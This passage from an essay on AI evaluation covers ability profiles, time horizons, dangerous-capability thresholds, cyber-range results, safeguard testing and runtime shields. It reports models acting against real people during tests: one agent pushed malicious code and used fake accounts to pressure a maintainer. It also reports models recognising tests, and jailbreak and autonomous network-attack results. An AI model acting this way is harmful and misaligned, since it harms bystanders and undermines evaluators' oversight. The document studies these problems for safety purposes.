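If every demand can take six levels, from 0 to 5, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations. The model's abilities cover 2 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 90 of them, or 7%.

Most of these 90 combinations are not safe. Psychologists usually define ability as the level at which a person succeeds half the time. If the same definition applies here, and success on each scale is independent of the others, the model would complete a task that matches all four abilities only 0.5⁴, or 6%, of the time. Suppose the success rate on a scale is 88% one level below the ability and 98% two levels below it. An evaluator who requires 95% can then accept only tasks that are at least two levels below the model's ability on every scale where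 they make any demand. Only three combinations remain, all for questions that need specialist knowledge up to level 2 and no reasoning about numbers, logic or other people.

A hospital could explain this region to its staff, which would be hard to do with a confidence threshold. But the region is still a prediction, so evaluators would have to test it on new tasks before certifying it.

### Time horizons

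METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by the time a task takes a skilled person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method behind its well-known chart. Several software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, there were too few valid times, so METR used an expert's value. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's results:

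ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The number α reflects the system's ability, and β reflects how much less likely success becomes each time the human time doubles. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

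As a map, this is a single line with one mark on it. The mark is a long way from a safe region, because the system fails on half of the tasks there. Many shorter tasks also fail. Solving the equation for a required success rate q gives the horizon at that rate:

t(q) = t(50%) × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/β)

Figures from OpenAI provide a rough value for β. The company estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks at OpenAI without human help, and published the results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. In March, the rates had been 23% and 13%. A fall from 46% to 35% for one doubling of the time gives β = 0.46. The table applies this slope to OpenAI's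 tasks and, on the assumption that it is similar there, to METR's:

| Required success rate | Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | Horizon on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 95% | 1.6 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 8 seconds | 1.6 minutes |

The 99% horizon is about a thousandth of the 50% horizon. If the slope stayed the same and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take three years to reach the present 50% horizon.

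The lower rows are extrapolations from two data points, and the true curve is probably less regular. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. A boundary anywhere in that range would therefore separate tasks of almost equal difficulty.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks are impossible because of a fault, even a perfect system cannot exceed 99%.

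### How far to trust a boundary in hours

Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the error is usually a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the best models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of which tasks to delegate.

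METR's 80% horizon, read from the same curve, is even harder to estimate. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, estimated that METR's 80% figures were off by an order of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons based on benchmarks with AI companies' internal data. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for comparable models. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam derived the benchmark figures indirectly, from a general index of AI capability. But automatically scored tasks do tend to be tidier than ordinary work.

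The type of task may matter more than its length. At OpenAI, the agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of this gap may come from differences in length, but doubling the length lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

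Tasks that call for judgement are another weak area. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Evaluators can still use human time as a variable but should draw a separate curve for each type of work.

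### More instructions, more errors

Operators often give a model a long list of rules. The number of rules is easy to count, so it could serve as a measure of difficulty that needs no human ratings. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, had seven small or inexpensive models copy texts of random words while replacing certain words according to a list. A program checked every word and distinguished three kinds of error:

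- losing the place in the text
- applying a rule wrongly
- changing a word that no rule covers

Kutomanov then fitted a separate curve for each kind of error and each kind of load, such as the length of the text or the number of rules. The number of rules at which a model still made half of the replacements correctly ranged from 10 to 36 across models. The models ranked differently on other kinds of load. They differed most in their response to the density of replacements. Raising it from the lowest to the highest level multiplied the odds of losing the place by between 100 and 5.7 trillion, depending on the model. An operator who knew only how many rules a model could handle might therefore fail to predict how it would perform on a text in which most words needed replacing.

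Kutomanov's earlier work reported the number of rules that a model could follow with 95% success, but this study uses the 50% level instead. Requests with the same number of rules vary in difficulty, and the size of this spread changes with the number of rules. Easier and harder requests balance out at the 50% level but not at 95%, where a request that is much easier than average can add at most 5 percentage points, while a much harder one can subtract far more. The 95% estimate therefore depends on the assumed size of the spread. This makes the 50% level easier to measure, but an operator needs the 95% level.

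Counting only successful replacements can also hide unwanted changes. Dipankar Sarkar examined earlier answers by GPT-4o mini that had kept their line structure. Among those in which the model had changed words it should have left alone, 66% had every required replacement correct. Kutomanov also cites a study in which Gamage gave Mistral Large 3 a set of rules. The model obeyed 73% of the prohibitions at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, but still carried out every required action. A test of only the required actions would not have revealed this decline, so evaluators should measure obedience to prohibitions separately.

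### Whether people can tell where a model succeeds

Most users have no ability profile or fitted curve and rely on their own sense of what is easy, which predicts a model's reliability only roughly. For example, people find it easy to click through a visual menu, but AI systems have long been worse at this than at programming tasks that take a person much longer.

Users who misjudge where a model is reliable can compensate if they notice its wrong answers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this in a second human study, in which participants labelled models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as difficult. The researchers found only two regions where the models made few errors and people caught most of them: easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

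Anagrams are hard to solve but easy to check, since anyone can compare the letters. This suggests evaluators should record both how difficult a task is and how easily a user can verify the answer. A hospital might let a model attempt difficult work that a nurse can check in a minute, and withhold easier work that nobody will check. The participants were mostly non-experts and the models are now old, so a hospital would have to repeat the test with its own staff.

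### When success is the danger

A region of reliable success can include dangerous tasks, just as a region of confident answers can. The General Scales assessor would place a harmful request in the reliable region if the request made few demands on the model. A user can take advantage of this by splitting a hard, harmful project into easy steps.

For dangerous tasks, the relevant part of the curve is below the 50% mark. A company that delegates its accounts needs a success rate of 95% or 99%, but an attacker may be satisfied with 10%, because 20 independent attempts at that rate give an 88% chance of at least one success. With the slope estimated from OpenAI's figures, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 10% of the time on tasks that take a person about 750 hours. Evaluators who compare a model with a threshold for dangerous capabilities should therefore look at tasks much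 longer than its 50% horizon.

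## Reporting dangerous capabilities

Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They want to know whether the model can succeed in any realistic setting, even occasionally. The companies that build the most advanced models have published safety frameworks that define thresholds for these capabilities and the precautions that apply above them. The tests usually produce a verdict for each capability.

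### From test results to a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For cybersecurity, OpenAI defines Critical by two abilities, either of which is enough:

- finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turning them into working attacks without human help
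- devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal"

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, organizes its chapters by these thresholds. In biology, for example, one group of tests checks whether a model reaches High and another checks whether it reaches Critical.

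These thresholds concern what a model can do. If S is the set of all settings in which someone could use the model, crossing the threshold means

∃s ∈ S: the model succeeds in s.

One clear success is enough to show that an AI system has a dangerous capability. Failures cannot rule the capability out, because someone with better tools, more time or different instructions might still succeed. Evaluators who see only failures therefore have to judge whether they tried hard enough.

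### "Could not rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. These included measures against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but said that, unlike with its earlier models, it could not rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

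In the summer of 2026, the same result occurred at OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity. After preliminary tests of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused Astra and released it about a month later. By then, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system in expert-led tests and built working attacks on them, and OpenAI had classified it as Critical (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026).

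"Could not rule out" corresponds to the label "unknown" in a region report, and in these cases the developers treated unknown as unsafe. This is the cautious choice, but stricter safeguards also turn away people with legitimate questions.

Developers may also use the phrase either because the model is close to the threshold or because the tests have become too easy to show that it is not. In the second case, every new model will get the same result, so readers will learn nothing about how the models differ. Developers can prevent this by listing which tests the model passed, which it failed, and what further evidence would settle whether it is close to the threshold.

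### What the Zero Energy test covers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before and after their release. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI has since built harder networks, the hardest of which is Zero Energy (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and did not plant any weaknesses for the models to find. Experts reviewed the network's security design.

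Each model had to gain administrative control of one part of the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

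Wilks's bound also applies to successes, and it puts GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at 78% or more, with 95% confidence. AISI has therefore certified one cell of the deployment space as unsafe at a measured rate. The table shows where that cell lies, based on the conditions that Zorz and Thesis9 list and on AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

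| Condition | Setting in the test | Settings that stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards | Off | On, as in public use |
| Defenders | Automated security software only | People or AI systems that watch and respond |
| Starting position | No login details, but more internal access than AISI intended | Fully outside the network |
| Network | Small, on the company's own machines, no real users | Large, with cloud services, real users and old equipment |
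| Protections | Updates from before September 2026, one built-in protection off | Up to date, with all protections on |
| Goal | Control of one part of the network | Staying hidden, keeping access or causing damage |
| Human help | None | A person working with the model |
| Internet access | Off | On |

The extra access came from a mistake in the setup. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately, which will divide this cell in two.

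Some of the unknown settings would probably make an attack harder, such as a security team that responds to alarms, while others would make it easier, such as an expert who steers the model. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair description of the models' abilities, but the success rate against a real company could be lower than 78%. All 12 runs also attacked the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed against other networks.

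According to AISI, the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. The unknown cells in the table hardly weaken this conclusion, because a model meets the threshold if it has the capability in even one setting. The models' extra access weakens it more, because OpenAI's definition requires an attack from start to finish and the models had help with the start. A company deciding how to protect its own network is answering a different question, for which the table is more useful than the rating.

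A model's measured capabilities depend heavily on the test conditions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas AISI found that the same model compromised a hardened network in every completed run. Both results can be right, because the two evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular also scored the models on evasion, which matters most where defenders are watching. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the large improvement that AISI saw between these two models may not carry over to networks with active defenders.

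### Testing before and after safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards measures what it can do, while testing it with safeguards measures what it will do for an ordinary user. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report both. At the time, Anthropic reported capabilities without safeguards for Claude 3.5, Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI reported both for o1.

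Bowen and colleagues illustrated their proposal with four models from 2024. They measured each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions too harmless to trigger its filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and recorded how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
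| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A buyer could not distinguish GPT-4o from o1 using only the first column of results, or o1 from Gemini using only the second, although o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini if someone stole its weights and removed its safeguards. The researchers judged o1 suitable for access through OpenAI's own servers, provided the weights stay secure, and suggested that Claude and Gemini might be safe with broader access. Their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance were arbitrary. They had no access to the models without safeguards, so the first column is only a substitute for the test they recommend.

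Evaluators now sometimes get that access. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate classifiers to block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio received one version with both safeguards, one without the classifiers and one with neither.

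One test used requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. With both the model's safety training and the classifiers in place, the system refused every request. Without the classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused, so its training had contributed little to the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request even without the classifiers. Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem until someone got past the classifiers.

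Testing without safeguards has its own dangers. In July 2026, AISI gave a cybersecurity challenge and access to the open internet to models that had some safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

### When an attacker chooses the cell

Suppose that a model has 1,000 equally common cells of use and gives dangerous help in only one of them, in half of all attempts. An ordinary user's risk is the average over the cells, weighted by how often each occurs:

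Σ w(c) p(c) = 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05%.

Here w(c) is a cell's share of use and p(c) the rate of dangerous help in it. But someone who wants that help will look for the worst cell, so their chance in each attempt is

max p(c) over all c in R,

where R is the set of cells they can reach. This is 50%, and it would still be 50% if the model had a million safe cells. A certified volume of 99.9% says almost nothing about this user. This is a strong argument for a verdict: if one reachable cell is dangerous enough, the developer should not release the model, and the rest of the map is irrelevant.

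Low success rates don't provide much protection either. If a model broke into a certain type of network in only 1% of attempts, and each attempt cost $168, an attacker would pay about $16,800 per success.

The reply to this argument concerns R. The developer controls access, safeguards and user vetting, which are all variables of the deployment space. A map that includes them shows which restrictions would keep an attacker from reaching the dangerous cell, while a verdict of "too dangerous" shows only that some restriction is necessary. How well this reply works depends on how people get the model.

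It largely fails with open weights. Anyone can download the model, retrain it to stop refusing and run it without monitoring, so R includes every cell with safeguards off. The developer also cannot withdraw the model later. Only the result without safeguards matters here, so a verdict based on it is enough. A map could still help network owners prepare. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, open models will reach the level of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027.

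With public access through the developer's own servers, the reply depends on how well the safeguards withstand a determined search. In tests with jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This sounds like a large improvement. But if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would still have a chance of

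1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%

of succeeding at least once. After 50 attempts, it would be 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless. A long attack also needs many answers, which gives the safeguards many opportunities to stop it, unless the attacker has found a jailbreak that works nearly every time.

The calculation suggests the number of attempts matters as much as the refusal rate. OpenAI also monitors use and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. An evaluator who wants to certify public access would have to test all these measures together, against skilled people with plenty of time. AISI's test of Zero Energy leaves the cell for public access unknown.

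The reply works best for vetted access. OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals, and continues to monitor how they use it. These professionals need the ability that makes the model dangerous, because they must find a flaw before they can repair it. If OpenAI had to make a single verdict on the model, it would have to either withhold that ability from them or give it to everyone.

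Still, vetting has to be very reliable, since one malicious user may be enough to cause serious harm. If one in every 10,000 approvals went to a malicious person, a programme with 10,000 members would have a 63% chance of including at least one. A stolen account would pose the same risk. Evaluators should therefore test what a malicious member could do before anyone noticed, as well as measure how many applicants the vetting rejects.

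### Models that recognise a test

Developers and evaluators can set every condition discussed so far, but they cannot directly control whether the model recognises a test. If the model behaves better when it recognises one, the results may not apply to real use. Shakhovska and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their theorem, which shows that an input that stays constant throughout an evaluation can hide a difference that appears only later.

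In the most serious run of AISI's July challenge, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. The model had described its targets as simulated, which raised the possibility that it would have left them alone if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this for AISI by replaying the run:

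1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, as it stood just before the malicious submission.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

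With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the facts about the target made no visible difference to what it did. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though this result is consistent with a true rate of up to 31%.

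An evaluator who had only questioned the model would have labelled this cell safe. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that a real person would be harmed. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

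The researchers then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to anyone other than that target. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why the models held back in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
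| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored 0% for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly judged the attack harmful or outside its task.

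Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. But Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in the newer models and could not determine whether better alignment or test recognition explained the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

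A short calculation shows what would have to be true. Let r be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, p₁ its failure rate in those runs and p₀ its failure rate in the others. Then

observed rate = r p₁ + (1 − r) p₀.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. It would then have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to bring the observed rate down to 0.3%. If it recognised the test less often, something else must have contributed to the improvement. But if it recognised the test in 90% of runs, an observed rate of 0.3% would still mean a rate of 3% in real use, ten times as high.

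Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, so the usual formula gives an upper bound of 1% on its attempt rate, with 95% confidence. If the model recognised the test in 90% of runs, only 30 runs would resemble real use, and the bound would rise to 9.5%. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of runs in which the model showed no signs of recognising the test, and the failure rate in those runs.

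Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. In July, Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real, and OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that models believed they were in a simulation.

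A region report therefore counts a failure against the model even if the model recognised the test, but marks the cell unknown after a pass with signs of recognition. In capability tests, failure is more ambiguous than success because the model could be hiding the ability. A model cannot fake an ability it lacks, so the successes against Zero Energy count whether or not the models recognised the test.

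Evaluators tell whether a model has recognised a test mainly by reading its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down. This method may also become less useful. InfoQ reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor.

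## Keeping the system inside the certified region

A map of safe and unsafe regions protects people only if something keeps the system out of the unsafe ones. The warehouse manager may know that the robot is safe in 4,995 of the 5,000 cells, but the robot will still drive into the other five unless a fence, a person or software stops it. A gate is a mechanism that decides at run time whether the current case is in the certified safe region. A fallback is what the system does when the gate decides that the case is outside it. The robot's gate could check the robot's position against the map several times a second, and the fallback could be to stop and call staff.

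Control engineers have long built systems this way. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes the widely used Simplex architecture, in which one controller runs the system and a simpler backup can override it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that such protection depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. If the robot's position estimate is wrong, its gate will look up the wrong cell.

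The fallback has to be safe and start in time. Stopping is a good fallback for a warehouse robot but impossible for an aircraft in flight. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) explains that blocking only the last dangerous action can fail because a car, for example, may already be going too fast for its brakes to prevent a collision. When the warehouse robot is moving at two metres per second, its gate has to react while a person is still 2.5 metres away, the distance at which the value function from the section on reachable states falls to zero.

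### Safety Nets for aircraft

Unusually, designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems already have a table with the right advice for every situation on a grid. But even a reduced table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 GB, and the system would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Neural networks can compress the table but make mistakes. A Safety Net uses the network where it agrees with the table and the table everywhere else.

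Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe the original version, which Mathieu Damour and colleagues published in 2021:

1. Divide the space of encounters into boxes along the lines of the table's grid.
2. For each box, use a verification tool to check that any advice the network could give there is consistent with the table.
3. Store the table's entries for every box where the tool cannot confirm this.
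4. In flight, check whether the present encounter lies in a stored box. If it does, use the stored advice, and otherwise use the network.

Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and set the time to closest approach to zero, which left 304,000 boxes. Their two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%.

Christensen and colleagues built new Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems, one that orders turns and one that orders climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the table's advice wherever a network was wrong.

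| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored advice | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network just needs more stored advice.

The researchers compare these sizes with the 4 GiB of the fuller system, which makes the saving look larger than it is. For the simplified systems, a plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would take only about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the second Safety Net to about 20 MiB. They also warn that their sizes do not apply to the real ACAS X, whose grids would be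 far larger.

The guarantee is weaker between grid points. Damour and colleagues proved agreement throughout each box, but the new version checks only the grid points and rounds every encounter in flight to the nearest one. The grid for turns has 41 values for each angle, or about one every 9 degrees, so rounding can be off by 4.5 degrees. If the other aircraft is 10,000 feet away, an error that large misplaces it by almost 800 feet, which is more than the 500 feet within which Bak and Tran counted a collision in their study of the ACAS Xu prototype. Christensen and colleagues leave for future work the task of extending the guarantee to the space between points.

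The Safety Net is also guaranteed only to agree with the table, so it will repeat any advice in the table that leads to a collision. And the method requires a right answer for every grid point, which nobody has for a busy warehouse or a conversation.

### Shielding only where the map has gaps

Without a reference table, engineers can use a shield, a program that checks each action a learned controller proposes and replaces any that breaks a rule. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 controllers for each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, the five best controllers had no collisions in 100 trials, yet a formal verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. In another set of runs, these five had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and no collisions with one.

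The shield replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions, but it had to check every one, which multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40. The researchers used a map to avoid most of these checks:

1. Divide the input space into safe and unsafe boxes with ε-ProVe, the sampling method described earlier.
2. Try to prove each "safe" box safe with a formal verifier, and relabel it if the verifier finds a counterexample.
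3. Merge the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 per controller, into fewer and larger ones, so that the gate can check them quickly.
4. Switch the shield on only when the present input lies in one of the merged boxes.

Merging takes in some safe inputs as well. This wastes computing time but doesn't endanger anyone, since the shield leaves safe actions alone.

In the simpler task, the shield was now active 29% to 45% of the time, and computing took 13 to 22 times as long as with the bare controller. The second task used a robot with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The shield was active less than 4% of the time for three of the five controllers and more than half the time for the other two. The researchers skipped the formal proofs in this task, so the gate relied on ε-ProVe's statistical bound. They also note that neither the controller nor the shield can detect an obstacle that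 stands between two lidar beams.

### FEARL: a small verified module beneath a large model

Newer robots often use foundation models, large pretrained networks that can follow spoken or written instructions and interpret images. These models are far too large for the verifiers to check. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, address this with a design called FEARL, which splits the controller in two. The foundation model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A tiny network, with two layers of 32 units, uses this list and readings from safety sensors to choose the action.

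The safety rules refer only to the sensor readings. For example, if the three leftmost lidar beams all measure less than 20 centimetres, the robot must not turn left or drive forward. The small network must satisfy this rule for every list of numbers the foundation model could send. A certificate for the small network therefore holds even if the foundation model misreads the image.

The researchers mapped the small network with an extended version of ε-ProVe, which allows up to 0.5% of the certified volume to be unsafe, and used a shield in the uncertified part. They tested a simple arena, indoor navigation with two different foundation models, and outdoor navigation with a four-legged robot, all in simulation:

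| Task | Certified volume | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

No violations occurred in any task with the shield. For the off-the-shelf model, the shield prevented about 3 violations per 100 runs but reduced successes by about 12 per 100, even though it replaced only about one action in 90. A shield picks an action that obeys the rules, but that action may not bring the robot closer to its goal. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a collision is than an unfinished trip.

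Corsi and colleagues then moved an indoor controller to a physical robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8%) without it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. The shield probably helped, because if it made no difference, the chance that all five collisions would fall in the unshielded runs would be only about 2%. But zero collisions in 18 runs is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as about 15%.

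The map for the physical robot also had a weaker guarantee than stated. To save time, the researchers drew only 100 samples per box instead of 3,500, but still reported a 0.5% limit on the unsafe share with 97.6% confidence. By Wilks's bound, 100 samples without a failure support that limit with only 39% confidence, or a limit of 3.7% with 97.6% confidence.

Another weakness is that the gate treats missing lidar readings as open space. When a beam returns no valid reading, the software fills in the maximum distance of three metres. A surface that reflects the beam away could cause this. A more cautious gate would treat a missing reading as uncertified and slow the robot down.

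### Certified volume and certified traffic share

In the table, a larger certified volume does not always mean fewer interventions by the shield. The custom indoor model had the smallest certified volume, but the shield replaced only 0.12% of its actions. The off-the-shelf model had a larger certified volume, and the shield replaced over nine times as many. The earlier study of shielding also found no direct correlation between the size of the unsafe regions and the number of interventions.

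The reason is that

share of actions replaced = (share of steps in the uncertified region) × (share of those steps with an unsafe proposal),

and the certified volume determines neither factor. Corsi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the first one:

share of steps in the uncertified region ≤ d × (uncertified volume).

Here d is the density of the robot's visits at the place it visits most, divided by what the density would be if its visits were spread evenly over the space. If the visits are even, d is 1, but this is rare in practice. Suppose the five uncertified cells in the warehouse are in front of the loading bay, and the robot spends 2% of its time there. These cells take up 0.1% of the floor, so the robot visits them 20 times as often as it would if its visits were even. Its certified volume is 99.9%, but its certified traffic share, the share of expected use that falls in the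 certified region, is 98%. If the same five cells were in a corner where the robot never went, the traffic share would be 100%.

Developers can use certified volume before anyone has used the system, and increasing it is a reasonable training goal. A buyer needs the traffic share, which an operator can estimate by running the gate on recorded trips and counting how often the robot was outside the region. The share of replaced actions is a poor substitute because a robot can spend a long time outside the region while still proposing safe actions.

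### Language models as their own gates

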